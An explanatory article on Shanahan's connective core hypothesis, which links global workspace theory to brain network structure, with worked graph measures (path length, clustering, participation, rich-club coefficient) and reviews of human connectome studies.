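# Shanahan's connective core and dynamical coalitions in brain networks

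## Global workspace theory and the language of networks

The psychologist Bernard Baars introduced global workspace theory in 1988 to explain how some of the brain's activity becomes conscious. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when a mechanism of limited capacity, the global workspace, makes it available to all of these processes at once. Around 2010, Murray Shanahan, then professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, restated the theory as a claim about how the brain is wired. On Shanahan's account, the workspace corresponds to a small set of richly interlinked hub regions, the connective core, and temporary coalitions of brain processes compete to control it.

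The word "consciousness" covers several things, and the theory bears most directly on one of them. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) separates access consciousness, in which memory, speech and movement can all use a piece of information, from phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of an experience apart from any use. Researchers still dispute whether that distinction matters. The paper also separates the level of consciousness (awake, drowsy, comatose) from its content (a red rose rather than a yellow sun). Anaesthetics change the level, whereas experiments with barely visible pictures concern content.

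### Baars's theory

Baars wanted to explain why conscious experience is serial and narrow when the nervous system that produces it is parallel, enormous and mostly unconscious. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (Baars, Geld and Kozma, 2021) describes the original theory as purely psychological, with no claim about the role of the cortex. Baars modelled it on "blackboard" systems from artificial intelligence, in which separate programs, each expert in one part of a problem, read from and write to a shared memory.

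The brain's counterparts to those programs are specialist processes, such as recognising a face or parsing speech. In *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, Shanahan (2010) describes these processes as alternating between competition and broadcast. Specialists first compete, alone or in coalitions, for exclusive influence over the workspace. The workspace then broadcasts its state to all the specialists. Each responds in its own way, and the responses feed the next round of competition. Processing that stays within the specialists remains unconscious.

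Binocular rivalry illustrates why the theory includes competition. When an experimenter shows a vertical grating to a person's left eye and a horizontal one to the right, the person usually sees one grating for a few seconds and then the other, rather than a criss-cross pattern, although neither stimulus has changed. Baars, Geld and Kozma compare broadcast to a fire alarm, which has to reach everybody because nobody can know beforehand which responders will be needed.

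In later work on the brain, *Global Workspace Dynamics*, Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013) estimate that one broadcast lasts about 100 to 200 milliseconds and holds between one and four unrelated items. They place the workspace in the cortex and the thalamus, a deep structure that exchanges signals with nearly all of the cortex. But they doubt that any single anatomical hub could support broadcast, because conscious contents are too varied. They instead propose a "functional hub", a capacity for broadcast that can arise in different places as the content changes. Whether broadcast depends on fixed hubs or on shifting routes is still the main open question about the connective core.

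### The global neuronal workspace

The best-developed brain version of the theory comes from Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache. *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) divides the brain into two computational spaces. One consists of specialised processors for perception, movement, memory, evaluation and attention, with mostly local connections. The other consists of neurons that send long axons (output fibres) to distant parts of the cortex and receive projections back. These workspace neurons amplify some processors and suppress others through descending connections. Several representations can coexist among the processors, but the workspace neurons are so heavily interconnected that only one pattern can be active among them at a time. Dehaene and Naccache set out the full hypothesis, which they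 called the global neuronal workspace, in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001).

The workspace neurons in this model are spread across many brain areas in varying proportions. According to the 1998 paper, an area's contribution depends on the share of its pyramidal cells that lie in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, where most long-range cortical connections originate. That share is especially large in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain, and in the inferior parietal cortex, towards the back.

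Access to the workspace comes through ignition, which Mashour and colleagues define as the "sudden, coherent, and exclusive activation of a subset of workspace neurons". The remaining workspace neurons are inhibited. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, found ignition in simulations of a hierarchy of cortical areas. Every stimulus, however brief, sent a short pulse of activity into the two lowest areas. If the stimulus lasted longer than a threshold, firing also reached the higher areas, whose feedback amplified the activity below, and activity kept reverberating through the whole loop. The response was therefore either a pulse that died away or a sustained state, with little in between.

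Human recordings broadly fit this pattern. Mashour and colleagues review experiments in which brain activity on trials with and without conscious perception diverges sharply about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. A strong stimulus alone is not enough, however. In the Collège de France lecture course *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, Dehaene (2026) treats attention as also necessary and classes a strong but unattended stimulus as "preconscious". The neuroscientist Victor Lamme and the philosopher Ned Block object that people may experience such stimuli without being able to report them. If so, ignition would mark access rather than experience itself.

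### Why Shanahan turned to networks

A hypothesis about layers 2 and 3 of the cortex applies only to animals that have such layers. The corresponding part of a bird's brain is organised in clusters of cells, and an octopus's nervous system differs even more, but crows make tools and octopuses show many signs of sophisticated cognition. In *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity*, a retrospective on this work, Shanahan recalls finding Dehaene's case compelling but largely confined to the human brain. Shanahan wanted a more general description that could then be mapped onto each species, and the 2010 book extends this aim to intelligent robots and extraterrestrials. Shanahan found that the pattern of connections in a network and the dynamics of the activity that runs over it were general enough for this.

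A network, or graph, is a set of nodes joined by links. In a brain network the nodes may be neurons, patches of cortex or whole regions. In the simplest case links have neither direction nor strength, though the measures below extend to networks in which they have both. The degree of a node is the number of its links. The path length between two nodes is the smallest number of links that leads from one to the other. For a network of N nodes, with d(i, j) the path length between nodes i and j, the mean path length is

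L = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × the sum of d(i, j) over all pairs of nodes.

A low value means that a signal can get from anywhere to anywhere in a few hops. The clustering coefficient measures how closely knit a node's surroundings are. If node i has degree k (at least 2), and e of the possible links among its k neighbours exist, then

C(i) = 2e / (k(k − 1)),

and the clustering coefficient of the network, C, is the average of C(i) over all nodes. In a network of friendships, C(i) is the fraction of pairs of a person's friends who are also friends with each other.

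### Small worlds

In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz described small-world networks, which combine short paths with high clustering. These networks are sparse, and their mean path length is close to that of a random network with the same numbers of nodes and links, but their clustering coefficient is much higher. Shanahan's interest in them makes sense because short paths let influence spread quickly through the system, dense local links let specialists work on their own, and sparseness limits the space and energy that wiring requires.

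Watts and Strogatz also described how to build a small-world network. They arranged the nodes in a ring and joined each to its nearest neighbours on either side. Then they went through the links and, with a small probability for each, moved one end to a node chosen at random.

A ring of 100 nodes, each linked to the two nearest on either side, has 200 links. Each node's four neighbours form six pairs, three of which are linked, so C is 0.50. Paths are long because each hop covers at most two places, so reaching the far side of the ring takes 25 hops. We can now move one end of a single link between adjacent nodes to the node directly opposite.

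| Network of 100 nodes and 200 links | Mean path length | Clustering coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ring lattice | 12.88 | 0.50 |
| Ring with one link moved across it | 10.18 | 0.49 |
| Random network (approximate) | 3.3 | 0.04 |

Moving one link in 200 shortens the average path by a fifth and lowers the clustering by 2 per cent. The path shortens so much because many pairs of nodes on opposite sides can use the shortcut. Clustering falls only slightly because the move affects just five nodes: the two that the link used to join, the two that neighboured both of them, and the one that receives the new link. (In his book, Shanahan counts only one node, which understates the loss but doesn't affect the argument.) On a smaller ring of 20 nodes, the same move lowers both measures by about a tenth, so little is gained.

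With one shortcut, the network is not yet a small world, because its mean path length of 10.18 is still three times the random value. Moving a tenth of the links creates roughly twenty shortcuts, which bring the mean path length within a few hops of the random value. Clustering falls much less. A triangle survives only if all three of its links stay in place, which has a probability of 0.9³, or about 0.73, so C should remain near 0.36, nine times the random value.

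### Modules and hubs

A rewired ring has no distinct parts, so it is a poor model of a brain with many specialized processes. A module is a group of nodes more densely connected to one another than to the rest of the network. Shanahan builds a modular small world by starting with separate, densely linked clusters and adding a few random links between them.

A modular network is not necessarily a small world. Shanahan's counterexample is a string of pearls, in which the modules form a line and each connects only to the next. Suppose there are 100 modules of five nodes, with every node linked to the other four in its module and a single link from each module to the next. If different nodes carry a module's two outward links, the clustering coefficient is about 0.84. But a path between two randomly chosen modules crosses about 34 links between modules on average, plus the links inside each module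 along the way, whereas a random network of the same size and density has a mean path length of about four. The number of crossings is roughly a third of the number of modules (Shanahan gives a half), so it increases with the length of the string.

The remedy is to treat each module as a single node and to join two modules if any link runs between their members. If this coarser network has short paths and each module is a small world, then the whole network is a small world.

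Traffic between modules may also concentrate on particular nodes. In *The Brain’s Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition*, Shanahan defines a hub as a node that has unusually many connections or lies on unusually many short paths. A connector hub links different modules, while a provincial hub links nodes within one module. The two can have the same number of connections, or degree, so degree alone does not distinguish them. A connective core consists only of connector hubs and the strong connections among them. A small-world network need not have connector hubs, because if the links between modules fall at random, traffic may spread over many ordinary nodes.

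### What brain maps measure

To apply these ideas to a brain, researchers first need a table of which regions connect to which. Regions can be connected in two senses. Structural connectivity consists of the physical pathways between brain regions or, in an artificial neural network, the links between units and their weights. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activity of two regions or units, usually a correlation over time.

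Tract tracing gives the most direct view of structure. An anatomist injects a dye or a modified virus into one region of a living animal's brain, and neurons carry it along their axons. After the animal dies, slices of its brain show where the tracer went, and therefore the direction of the pathway. Counts of labelled cells also give some indication of the pathway's strength. In people, researchers use diffusion MRI, which measures the movement of water molecules in small cubes of tissue. Water moves more easily along a bundle of axons than across it, so tractography software joins the preferred directions from cube to cube into estimated pathways. This method covers the whole living brain, but the fibres are inferred, and the scan does not show which way signals travel along them.

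Researchers derive functional connectivity from recordings of brain activity. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It locates these changes to within a few millimetres, but they lag several seconds behind the activity itself. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp that arise when large populations of neurons are active together. It tracks these voltages millisecond by millisecond but gives only a rough indication of where in the brain they originate.

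Structural and functional connections in the brain don't always match. Shanahan points out that two regions may be functionally connected when only indirect pathways join them, and that a direct pathway may have a negligible functional role. Correlated activity also doesn't establish that one region affects another, because both may be following a third. A region can therefore look like a hub in a map of correlated activity without being one in the wiring.

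## Shanahan's argument for a connective core

An animal has to choose among the things it can already do, and sometimes it has to combine skills it has never combined before. Shanahan argues that this requires any specialist process in the brain to be able to affect any other. Connecting them all directly would take too much wiring, but a small core of interlinked hubs can connect them with less. The 2010 book sets out this argument as part of a theory of consciousness. The 2012 paper in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* applies it to animal intelligence and mentions consciousness only briefly.

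### The crow that bent a wire

The main example in the 2012 paper is Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow. In a 2002 experiment, a small bucket of food sat at the bottom of a vertical tube. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* recounts that Betty's mate had flown off with the hooked tool that would have reached the bucket. Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and lifted the bucket out. Children fail this task up to the age of five, and most do not manage it until they are about eight.

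Shanahan contrasts Betty's problem with one that other researchers set for rooks. A rook had to drop a large stone into a wide tube to release a small stone, which it could then drop into a narrow tube to open a trapdoor. Rehearsing two or three steps ahead might be enough to solve this, because the apparatus suggests only a few actions. But nothing about a bucket in a tube suggests bending. On Shanahan's reading, Betty combined what she knew about pliable materials with what she knew about getting food with tools. A crow might try an enormous number of non-obvious things, and he doubts that a brain could go through them one at a time. A planning program keeps a list of the options it has yet to explore, and it is unclear what in a brain would do this.

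Betty has since become a weaker example. In *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016) report field experiments showing that the species bends tools naturally, so she may have applied an existing skill to a new material. Success at the task is also weak evidence of how an animal solved it. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* points out that one animal might transfer a familiar movement while another suppresses an old habit.

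This doesn't refute the argument, since Shanahan used the crow only as motivation and warned that explaining the particular experiments without more theory would probably produce "just-so stories". The same problem arises with people, as in the book's example of a cook who has no tin opener and opens a can of tomatoes with other household tools.

### Coalitions of coupled processes

Shanahan uses "process" to mean a specialised population of neurons with no sharp boundary. He compares processes to groups of shoppers in a department store, where an observer can pick out a family, a queue or a whole floor, depending on the purpose. Two processes are coupled when each continuously affects the other, so that neither comes first. A coalition is a temporary group of coupled processes.

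Shanahan illustrates this with a dog on a country walk that picks up the scent of a dead rat. Sniffing changes what reaches the dog's nose, the smell changes where the dog steps, and each step changes the smell. Sensory and motor processes therefore act as one coalition. When a familiar spaniel barks, this coalition breaks up and another, which produces social behaviour, replaces it. In dynamical systems terms, each coalition is an attractor, a pattern of activity that the system tends towards, and the bark changes which patterns are stable.

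A brain that worked only in this way could switch between behaviours but could not invent any, because each process would couple only with those that evolution or learning had already paired it with. Some animals may be even more limited. A female cricket steers towards a male's song, but she can't learn to steer towards food that makes a distinctive noise, because hearing the male and turning towards him are parts of a single process. New behaviour therefore needs processes that can be separated and a route by which they can combine in new ways.

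The 2012 paper calls this the coalition formation problem. Widely separated processes must be able to form a coalition that the wiring did not specify in advance. The coalition must also be useful, and it must exclude rival coalitions, because an animal cannot move left and right at once.

Shanahan uses the term "cognitive integration" for an animal's ability to bring everything it knows to bear on its situation. People often fall short of this. In Shanahan's example, someone removes the U-bend from under a sink and then empties its dirty water into the same sink, failing to apply what they know about where the water will go.

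The book calls this achievement the conscious condition, the state in which the whole system is brought to bear on the current situation. Its opposite is automatic behaviour, and Shanahan's summary of the book gives driving and cleaning one's teeth as examples. A man who tidies away his glasses while planning his holiday sees them well enough to pick them up, but later has no idea where he put them. In the conscious condition, the sight of the glasses would also have reached the processes that lay down memories. The conscious condition requires only that the processes within reach of a stimulus could alter what the person does, although most of them never do.

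### The frame problem

Cognitive integration raises the frame problem, an old difficulty from artificial intelligence. In the late 1960s, researchers describing actions in formal logic needed a way to avoid listing everything an action leaves unchanged. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Daniel Dennett saw in this a broader question of how a mind can find what is relevant among all the things it knows without checking each of them.

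Global workspace theory suggests that the checking can happen in parallel. If the current situation influences every process at once, each can become active or stay quiet depending on what it is sensitive to, and no central part of the brain has to compare them. This selects the processes that respond to the situation, but it doesn't determine how to combine them. There are far more possible combinations than processes. For example, 1,000 processes could form about 8.25 trillion different coalitions of five.

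Shanahan proposes that a coalition forms without the brain listing these combinations. Active processes recruit some partners and suppress others, all at the same time, until one coalition dominates. He compares this to a Hopfield network, a simple network of artificial neurons that stores patterns. Given a damaged version of a stored pattern, the network moves step by step to the nearest complete one, although each neuron responds only to the neurons connected to it. The comparison shows how local interactions can produce a global result, but not how a brain finds a new coalition, because a Hopfield network recovers what it has already learned. Shanahan accepts that the brain needs a more complex layout and richer dynamics.

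Leaving each process to respond for itself also assumes that it responds to the right things. A crow's knowledge of bending has no obvious relevance to a bucket until somebody thinks of a hook. Broadcast can deliver the sight of the bucket to the bending process, but something else has to make that process respond to it. In the book, Shanahan credits teaching with part of this. Parents and teachers bring the right materials together for a child, which greatly reduces the number of combinations to explore.

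### What hubs save and what they cost

Two processes can form a coalition only if signals can pass between them. Shanahan rejects the simplest arrangement, a direct link between every pair, because it would require too much wiring. He gives no figures, but 1,000 processes, for example, would need 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 links.

Suppose instead that 20 of the processes are hubs, all linked to one another, and that each of the remaining 980 processes is linked to one hub. The hubs need 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 links among themselves, and the other processes need 980. The total is 1,170, less than a quarter of one per cent of the original number. A signal can still get from any process to any other in at most three steps, going first to a hub, then to a second hub and then to its target.

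| Layout for 1,000 processes | Number of links | Steps between two ordinary processes |
|---|---|---|
| A direct link for every pair | 499,500 | 1 |
| 20 interlinked hubs | 1,170 | 2 or 3 |
| A single hub | 999 | 2 |
| Random network without hubs | 2,000 | about 5 |

Relying on hubs creates a bottleneck. If the 980 ordinary processes are spread evenly, each hub serves 49 of them, and each link between two hubs is the shortest route for 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs, which can't all use it freely at once. The arrangement is also fragile, because losing one hub would cut off 49 processes. Linking every process to two hubs would guard against this and bring the total to 2,150 links, which is still tiny. Shanahan expects real brains to have such alternative routes, so that damage to part of the core need not cause coma or loss of consciousness.

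### Two definitions of the core

Shanahan first defines the connective core for a network in which all links count equally. The core consists of the connector hubs and the links among them. He likens it to the major junctions of a road network and the motorways between them.

The second definition is for networks in which links have different strengths, or weights. Shanahan introduced it to describe a map of human brain wiring that Patric Hagmann and colleagues had published in 2008. It uses a threshold, θ:

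- A node belongs to the core if it is a hub, or if a link with a weight above θ joins it to a hub.
- A link belongs to the core if it joins two core nodes and its weight is above θ.

The two definitions can produce different cores. Suppose two connector hubs, A and B, share a link of weight 0.3, and an ordinary region, C, has a link of weight 0.8 to A. Under the first definition, the core is A, B and the link between them. Under the second, with θ at 0.5, the core gains C but loses the link between A and B, so B is still in the core but disconnected from the rest of it. Lowering θ to 0.2 restores that link. Shanahan gives no rule for choosing θ, so two researchers with the same map could draw cores of different sizes.

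Later work uses the term more loosely. *Graph measures in task-based fMRI* treats the connective core as another name for the rich club, a set of high-degree nodes that are unusually densely interlinked. A node's membership of a rich club depends on how many links it has, so it may not link different modules as a connector hub must. *Connective Core Structures in Cognitive Networks* applies the term to patterns of activity, and finds one part that stays the same across tasks and another that changes. Shanahan uses the term for wiring, so his core also differs from the "dynamic core" that Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi proposed, a cluster of interacting neurons whose membership changes from moment to moment.

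### Broadcast, coupling and competition

The connective core hypothesis in the book has two parts. First, the brain contains a pronounced connective core that can spread the influence of a process or coalition to the whole system. Second, only one coalition at a time can take over this core. The 2012 paper gives the core three roles.

The core is a *locus of broadcast* that spreads activity widely. When a crow sees a piece of wire, activity in its visual areas affects the core, which then activates processes for picking the wire up, pushing it, pecking at it or prodding with it. The core is also a *medium of coupling* that lets two processes with no direct link affect each other, so bending the wire and retrieving food could become parts of one coalition. It is also an *arena for competition*, where some coalitions exclude others because the core has too little capacity for every possible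 coalition to form through it.

In the book, Shanahan treats these roles as aspects of a single event. Processes compete to couple through the core. When one set of couplings dominates, it has won the competition and is also broadcasting, because the core connects to everything else.

The 2012 paper sums up the result as "unity from multiplicity, serial from parallel". Unity arises because one coalition, which any part of the brain could in principle have joined, determines the response. The states are serial because the core's limited capacity lets through one dominant state after another, though many parallel processes produce each one. These states are metastable, meaning that each lasts for a while and then gives way, either through its own dynamics or because of something in the outside world. Some members of an outgoing coalition can stay active and join a later one, which Shanahan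 suggests provides the memory that a chain of reasoning needs.

### A commuter at Victoria Station

The book illustrates the theory with a man crossing the foyer of Victoria Station in London on his way to work. He knows the journey so well that he doesn't notice himself stepping round a newspaper kiosk or apologising to someone he has bumped into. When an imaginary psychologist who can rewind time stops him at the steps to the Underground, he can recall almost nothing. In a second version, a crowd is blocking the entrance. Shanahan describes six snapshots of the man's brain in which four main coalitions appear. They are responsible for keeping him walking, drafting a report he has to finish, replaying a quarrel with his wife at breakfast, and responding to the crowd.

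| Snapshot | Connective core | Rest of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The report and the quarrel compete for control | The walking coalition guides him across the foyer |
| 2 | The quarrel wins | Walking continues |
| 3 | The quarrel still dominates | Its influence spreads everywhere, and walking continues |
| 4 | A new competition begins | Remnants of the quarrel compete with the response to the crowd |
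| 5 | The crowd wins | Its influence has yet to spread |
| 6 | The crowd still dominates | Its influence spreads, and another competition will follow |

Broadcasting the quarrel has no immediate effect on where the man walks. But memory processes reconstruct the breakfast scene, language processes compose an apology, and emotional processes make him regret what he said. He decides to phone home from the office, and working memory keeps the words ready. Shanahan supposes that all this has happened by the fourth snapshot. The crowd then makes his usual route unusable, and the coalition that wins access to the core includes the visual process that has recognised the crowd and the motor process that is slowing his steps. Afterwards he can tell the psychologist about it.

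The scene is a thought experiment, so it provides no evidence for the theory. Shanahan also warns against taking the functional labels in his diagram too seriously. But the scene does yield the prediction that events people can report should coincide with activity that dominates the core, while events that guide behaviour unnoticed should leave the core largely unaffected.

### Influence instead of messages

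Shanahan describes the workspace as a communications infrastructure, the set of connections through which local activity can affect the whole system. He wanted to avoid what Dennett mocked as the "Cartesian Theatre", a place in the brain where everything comes together and consciousness happens. Many other accounts describe the workspace as something that holds contents. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) describes it as a component that receives information from modules, processes it and broadcasts the result. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) defines it as a common representational space that modules use to share information.

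Shanahan describes broadcast in terms of influence rather than messages. Messages would require every process to use the same language. One process influences another if its activity affects what the other does. It conveys information if it can send a variety of signals and the receiving process responds differently to them. A third process need not receive the same signals. When something tickles a person, the processes that control speech, movement and memory may each receive a different pattern of activity, and it is enough that each responds in its own way. To find broadcast in a network, researchers should therefore test whether a change in one place affects activity elsewhere, but they need not find copies of a single message.

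Processes can easily do without a common code when they have had time to adjust to each other. This is harder when two processes have never worked together and have to affect each other usefully at the first attempt, which is the case that motivates the theory. Shanahan's answer relies on resemblance. He imagines a schoolboy who realises that a small assembly of building bricks would fit his toy catapult. The process for loading the catapult normally works with foam balls, but the bricks are similar enough in size and shape to engage it. This explains how one object can substitute for another, but it doesn't explain as well how processes as different as bending and fetching could work together. They might do so if each had already learned to respond to patterns of activity in the core, but those patterns would then amount to something like a common code.

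### Does a brain need a core?

The 2012 paper calls a connective core a prerequisite for sophisticated animal cognition. In the book, Shanahan makes the same point by asking how two processes with no existing pathway between them could become coupled except through a shared communications network. If a brain can't have a direct link between every pair of processes, some routes must be shared, but that doesn't mean they must run through hubs. A random network of 1,000 processes with 2,000 links has no core, yet it connects nearly every pair in about five steps. Its routes are longer and pass through processes that have other functions. This is a reason to prefer hubs, but it doesn't prove that a brain must have them.

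Some of Shanahan's own work also suggests that coalitions may not need a core. In his book, he writes that modular small-world networks seem to balance independent and coordinated activity whether or not they have a core, and he considers this balance essential for forming new coalitions. In a note, he adds that coalitions can also form through direct connections, although he thinks these connections are too inflexible to form new ones. His 2010 oscillator model produced temporary coalitions in a network without a core.

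The need to limit wiring also does not explain why a core should contain several hubs, since a single hub would need only 999 links to put every process within two steps of every other. The argument for several hubs has to rest on capacity, resistance to damage or the physical limits on how many connections one region can have.

Shanahan says explicitly that a connective core is not sufficient for intelligence, and that brains may first have evolved this layout to save space and energy. The theory also requires, among other things, separable processes, learned expertise and some way of favouring coalitions that are likely to turn out well. New Caledonian crows show how much may depend on learning. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* reports that some wild crows cut barbed tools from pandanus leaves. Captive adults that had never made such tools did not make them when given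 the leaves, even though they were skilled with sticks.

The argument therefore supports a weaker claim than Shanahan's. A core is an effective way to let many processes interact without much wiring, and it would help an animal that already has skills worth combining.

### Does a bottleneck produce a single winner?

Coalitions must compete for the core's limited capacity, but they could still share it. Shanahan makes this point with the example of a telephone network. When a line is busy, callers wait their turn or put up with a worse connection, and everyone gets a fair share. He assumes that in the core, by contrast, one coalition takes all the capacity.

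Shanahan's main reason is that an animal has only one body and must act coherently. This shows that it can't carry out two incompatible actions at once, but not that only one coalition can use the core. The commuter's quarrel, for example, occupies the core while a separate coalition moves his legs, so the coalition in the core doesn't control what he is doing. According to the 2012 paper, however, the winning coalition dictates the animal's behaviour. Action selection may also depend on structures outside the core. Shanahan presumes that the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that many researchers believe help to select actions, take part in the competition.

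Shanahan suggests a mechanism for exclusion, drawn from the work of the neuroscientist Pascal Fries. Groups of neurons are more receptive at some points in their rhythm than at others, so two groups communicate best when their rhythms are aligned to suit this. If two rival groups are out of step, a third can align with one of them but not both. If this happened throughout the core, one coalition would shut out the rest. Shanahan regards the evidence as preliminary. A wiring diagram alone could not show whether one coalition excludes the others, because the same connections could carry signals from several coalitions or only one, depending on timing.

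Behavioural experiments would not settle the question either. The 2012 paper proposes testing birds with puzzle boxes. Some boxes would be harder for a bird that plans forwards from the available tools, and others for a bird that plans backwards from the food. A bird that did equally well on both kinds might be combining the two strategies or breaking the task into smaller goals, and neither requires a connective core. Shanahan therefore also called for computer and robot models. The models available in 2012, including his own, showed competition, broadcast or temporary coalitions, but none combined all the features of the hypothesis.

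### What the theory says about experience

The hypothesis explains why a person can report, remember and act on some things and not others. Whether it also explains what experience feels like depends on what one thinks there is to explain. Shanahan considers a woman looking at a patch of red in a painting by Mark Rothko. The sight could remind her of a traffic light or make her turn away in boredom, but almost none of her possible responses occur. According to Tononi's theory of consciousness, even processes that play no part in her actual response contribute to the richness of her experience.

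Shanahan thinks this richness is partly an illusion, like the impression that a refrigerator light is always on. Whenever a person asks herself whether she is aware of some association with the colour, it comes to mind, so it seems to have been there all along. The connective core makes so many associations available on demand.

Shanahan does not directly answer the objection that this still leaves out the felt quality of red. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, he holds that nothing about a person's inner life is hidden in principle from someone who can observe both the brain and what the person says. He declines to say whether anything remains once a theory has accounted for both. If something does remain, he gives no argument that a network with a core would have it. The theory also takes a side in the dispute over experience without report. Lamme and Block suggest that people can experience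 a stimulus that has only local effects in the brain, but Shanahan's account would class such an experience as unconscious.

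## Maps of human brain wiring and the rich club

If the human brain has a connective core, a map of its wiring should show a few regions that link the modules and connect strongly with one another. Shanahan looked for these regions in one of the first detailed maps of the human cortex, which came out while he was working on his book. Later researchers tested directly whether the brain's hubs are more connected to one another than expected by chance, and extended the map to structures beneath the cortex.

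### The cortex in 66 regions

Hagmann, Cammoun and colleagues (2008), in *Mapping the Structural Core of Human Cerebral Cortex*, scanned five healthy men aged 24 to 32. They used diffusion spectrum imaging, a form of diffusion MRI that can distinguish fibres crossing inside the same small cube of tissue. They divided each cortex into 66 regions with recognisable anatomical borders, and those regions into 998 patches of about 1.5 square centimetres each. Tractography software traced about three million lines through the white matter, which contains the brain's long-range fibres, and stopped any line that turned too sharply. Between half and two-thirds of the lines joined two areas of cortex.

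Two patches counted as connected if at least one line ran between them. The weight of a connection was the number of lines per unit of cortical surface, corrected for the software's bias towards long fibres. About 3 per cent of the possible connections existed. By weight, 54 per cent of the wiring stayed within a single region, and 4 per cent crossed from one hemisphere to the other. The team also recorded the same men's brain activity at rest. Across the 66 regions, the weight of the structural connections accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in functional connectivity, which is some evidence that the estimated pathways are real.

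A clustering algorithm sorted the regions into six modules. Each hemisphere had a frontal module and a temporoparietal one. The other two straddled the midline, one centred on the posterior cingulate cortex and the other on the precuneus (a region on the inner surface of the parietal lobe) and the nearby visual cortex.

To separate connector hubs from provincial hubs, Hagmann and colleagues used the participation index, which measures how evenly a region's connections spread over the modules. If region i has k(i) connections, and k(i, m) of them lead to module m, then

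P(i) = 1 − the sum of (k(i, m) / k(i))² over all modules m.

A region with all ten of its connections in one module scores 0. If eight lead to one module and two to another, the score is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. The study counted a region as a connector hub if it scored at least 0.3 and the total weight of its connections was above average. All the connector hubs lay along the medial cortex, where the two hemispheres face each other, and they included the precuneus, the paracentral lobule and two parts of the anterior cingulate cortex.

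The same study describes a "structural core", which differs from a connective core. To find it, Hagmann and colleagues removed every patch with fewer than k connections, then every patch that this left with fewer than k, and so on until each remaining patch had at least k connections to other remaining patches. Patches towards the back of the medial cortex remained longest as k increased. The team used rankings on six network measures to choose eight regions in each hemisphere, including the precuneus, the posterior cingulate cortex and the inferior and superior parietal cortex. None of the eight is in the prefrontal cortex.

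### Reading a core off the map

Shanahan counts 12 connector hubs on this map. They form a line from the front of the brain to the back, and many of the heaviest connections run along it. His weighted definition of the core includes this whole line, so his core extends further forward than the structural core. His core includes the anterior cingulate cortex because that region links modules, though it is not among the eight regions Hagmann and colleagues chose.

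Shanahan describes a network of this shape as radial, because influence funnels in from the edges and fans out again from the centre. A result from Hagmann and colleagues supports this description. When they treated the two midline modules as one, connections with an end in that merged module made up over 70 per cent of the total weight of connections between modules. If five modules were all equally connected to one another, the share for each would be only 40 per cent.

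The map covers only the cortex, so Shanahan called it provisional. He named three missing structures that might matter: the basal ganglia, the amygdala (which is involved in emotion), and the thalamus (which may carry signals between cortical regions). He also pointed to another 2008 study, in which Yasser Iturria-Medina and colleagues included the thalamus and the basal ganglia. They found that the putamen, part of the basal ganglia, had a significant role in connecting the network.

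The location of this core poses a problem for the theory. The precuneus and the posterior cingulate cortex belong to the default mode network, a set of regions that are more active at rest than during demanding tasks. Yet someone solving an unfamiliar problem should use the core heavily. Shanahan replies that there are at least two modes of conscious activity. Coalitions in a wandering mind draw on the default mode network, while those dealing with novel situations draw on a cognitive control network, which includes parts of the prefrontal, anterior cingulate and parietal cortex. If so, different parts of the core may dominate at different times, which brings his view closer to the shifting "functional hub" that Baars and his colleagues proposed.

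### The rich-club coefficient

A brain's hubs could link its modules but have few connections with one another. In *Network maps of the human brain's rich club*, Sporns and van den Heuvel (2013) begin by asking, in almost the same terms as Shanahan, whether the brain has a "central connective core" and how much of the brain's resources it uses. They use the rich-club coefficient to find out.

The calculation, which Kim and Min (2020), in *Rich-club in the brain’s macrostructure*, set out step by step, begins with the choice of a degree, k. The researcher removes every node with k links or fewer, then counts the nodes that remain, N, and the links among them, E. The coefficient is the number of links present divided by the number possible:

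φ(k) = 2E / (N(N − 1)).

If five hubs remain, they could have 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 links with one another. If 8 of these exist, the coefficient is 0.8.

That number means little by itself, because nodes with many links are likely to have links with one another by chance. Researchers therefore rewire the network at random while keeping the degree of every node the same. For example, they can replace links A–B and C–D with A–D and C–B, after which all four nodes have as many links as before. They do this many times, calculate the coefficient for each rewired network and take the average. The normalised coefficient is

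φ-norm(k) = φ(k) / average φ(k) in the rewired networks.

If the rewired networks average 0.5, the five hubs have a normalised coefficient of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, or 60 per cent more links than expected from their degrees alone. A network has a rich club if this value stays above 1 over a range of k, though researchers disagree about which random networks make a fair comparison. The density of links among hubs in the rewired networks also limits how high the ratio can go. If those hubs had 90 per cent of their possible links, the normalised value could not exceed 1.11, even if every hub in the real network were linked to every other.

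A weighted version divides the total weight of the links among the hubs by the total weight of an equal number of the network's strongest links. If the 8 links among the hubs have a total weight of 4, and the network's 8 strongest links have a total weight of 5, the weighted coefficient is 0.8. Researchers normalise it in the same way.

### Twelve regions in the human brain

van den Heuvel and Sporns (2011), in *Rich-Club Organization of the Human Connectome*, applied this test to scans of 21 healthy people. They divided the brain into 82 regions, 68 in the cortex and 14 below it, and kept the connections that appeared in at least three-quarters of the participants. For values of k from 11 to 17, the hubs had more connections with one another than those in 1,000 rewired networks did. The result also held when the researchers weighted each connection by the number of estimated fibres or by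 a measure of how consistently water moved along them.

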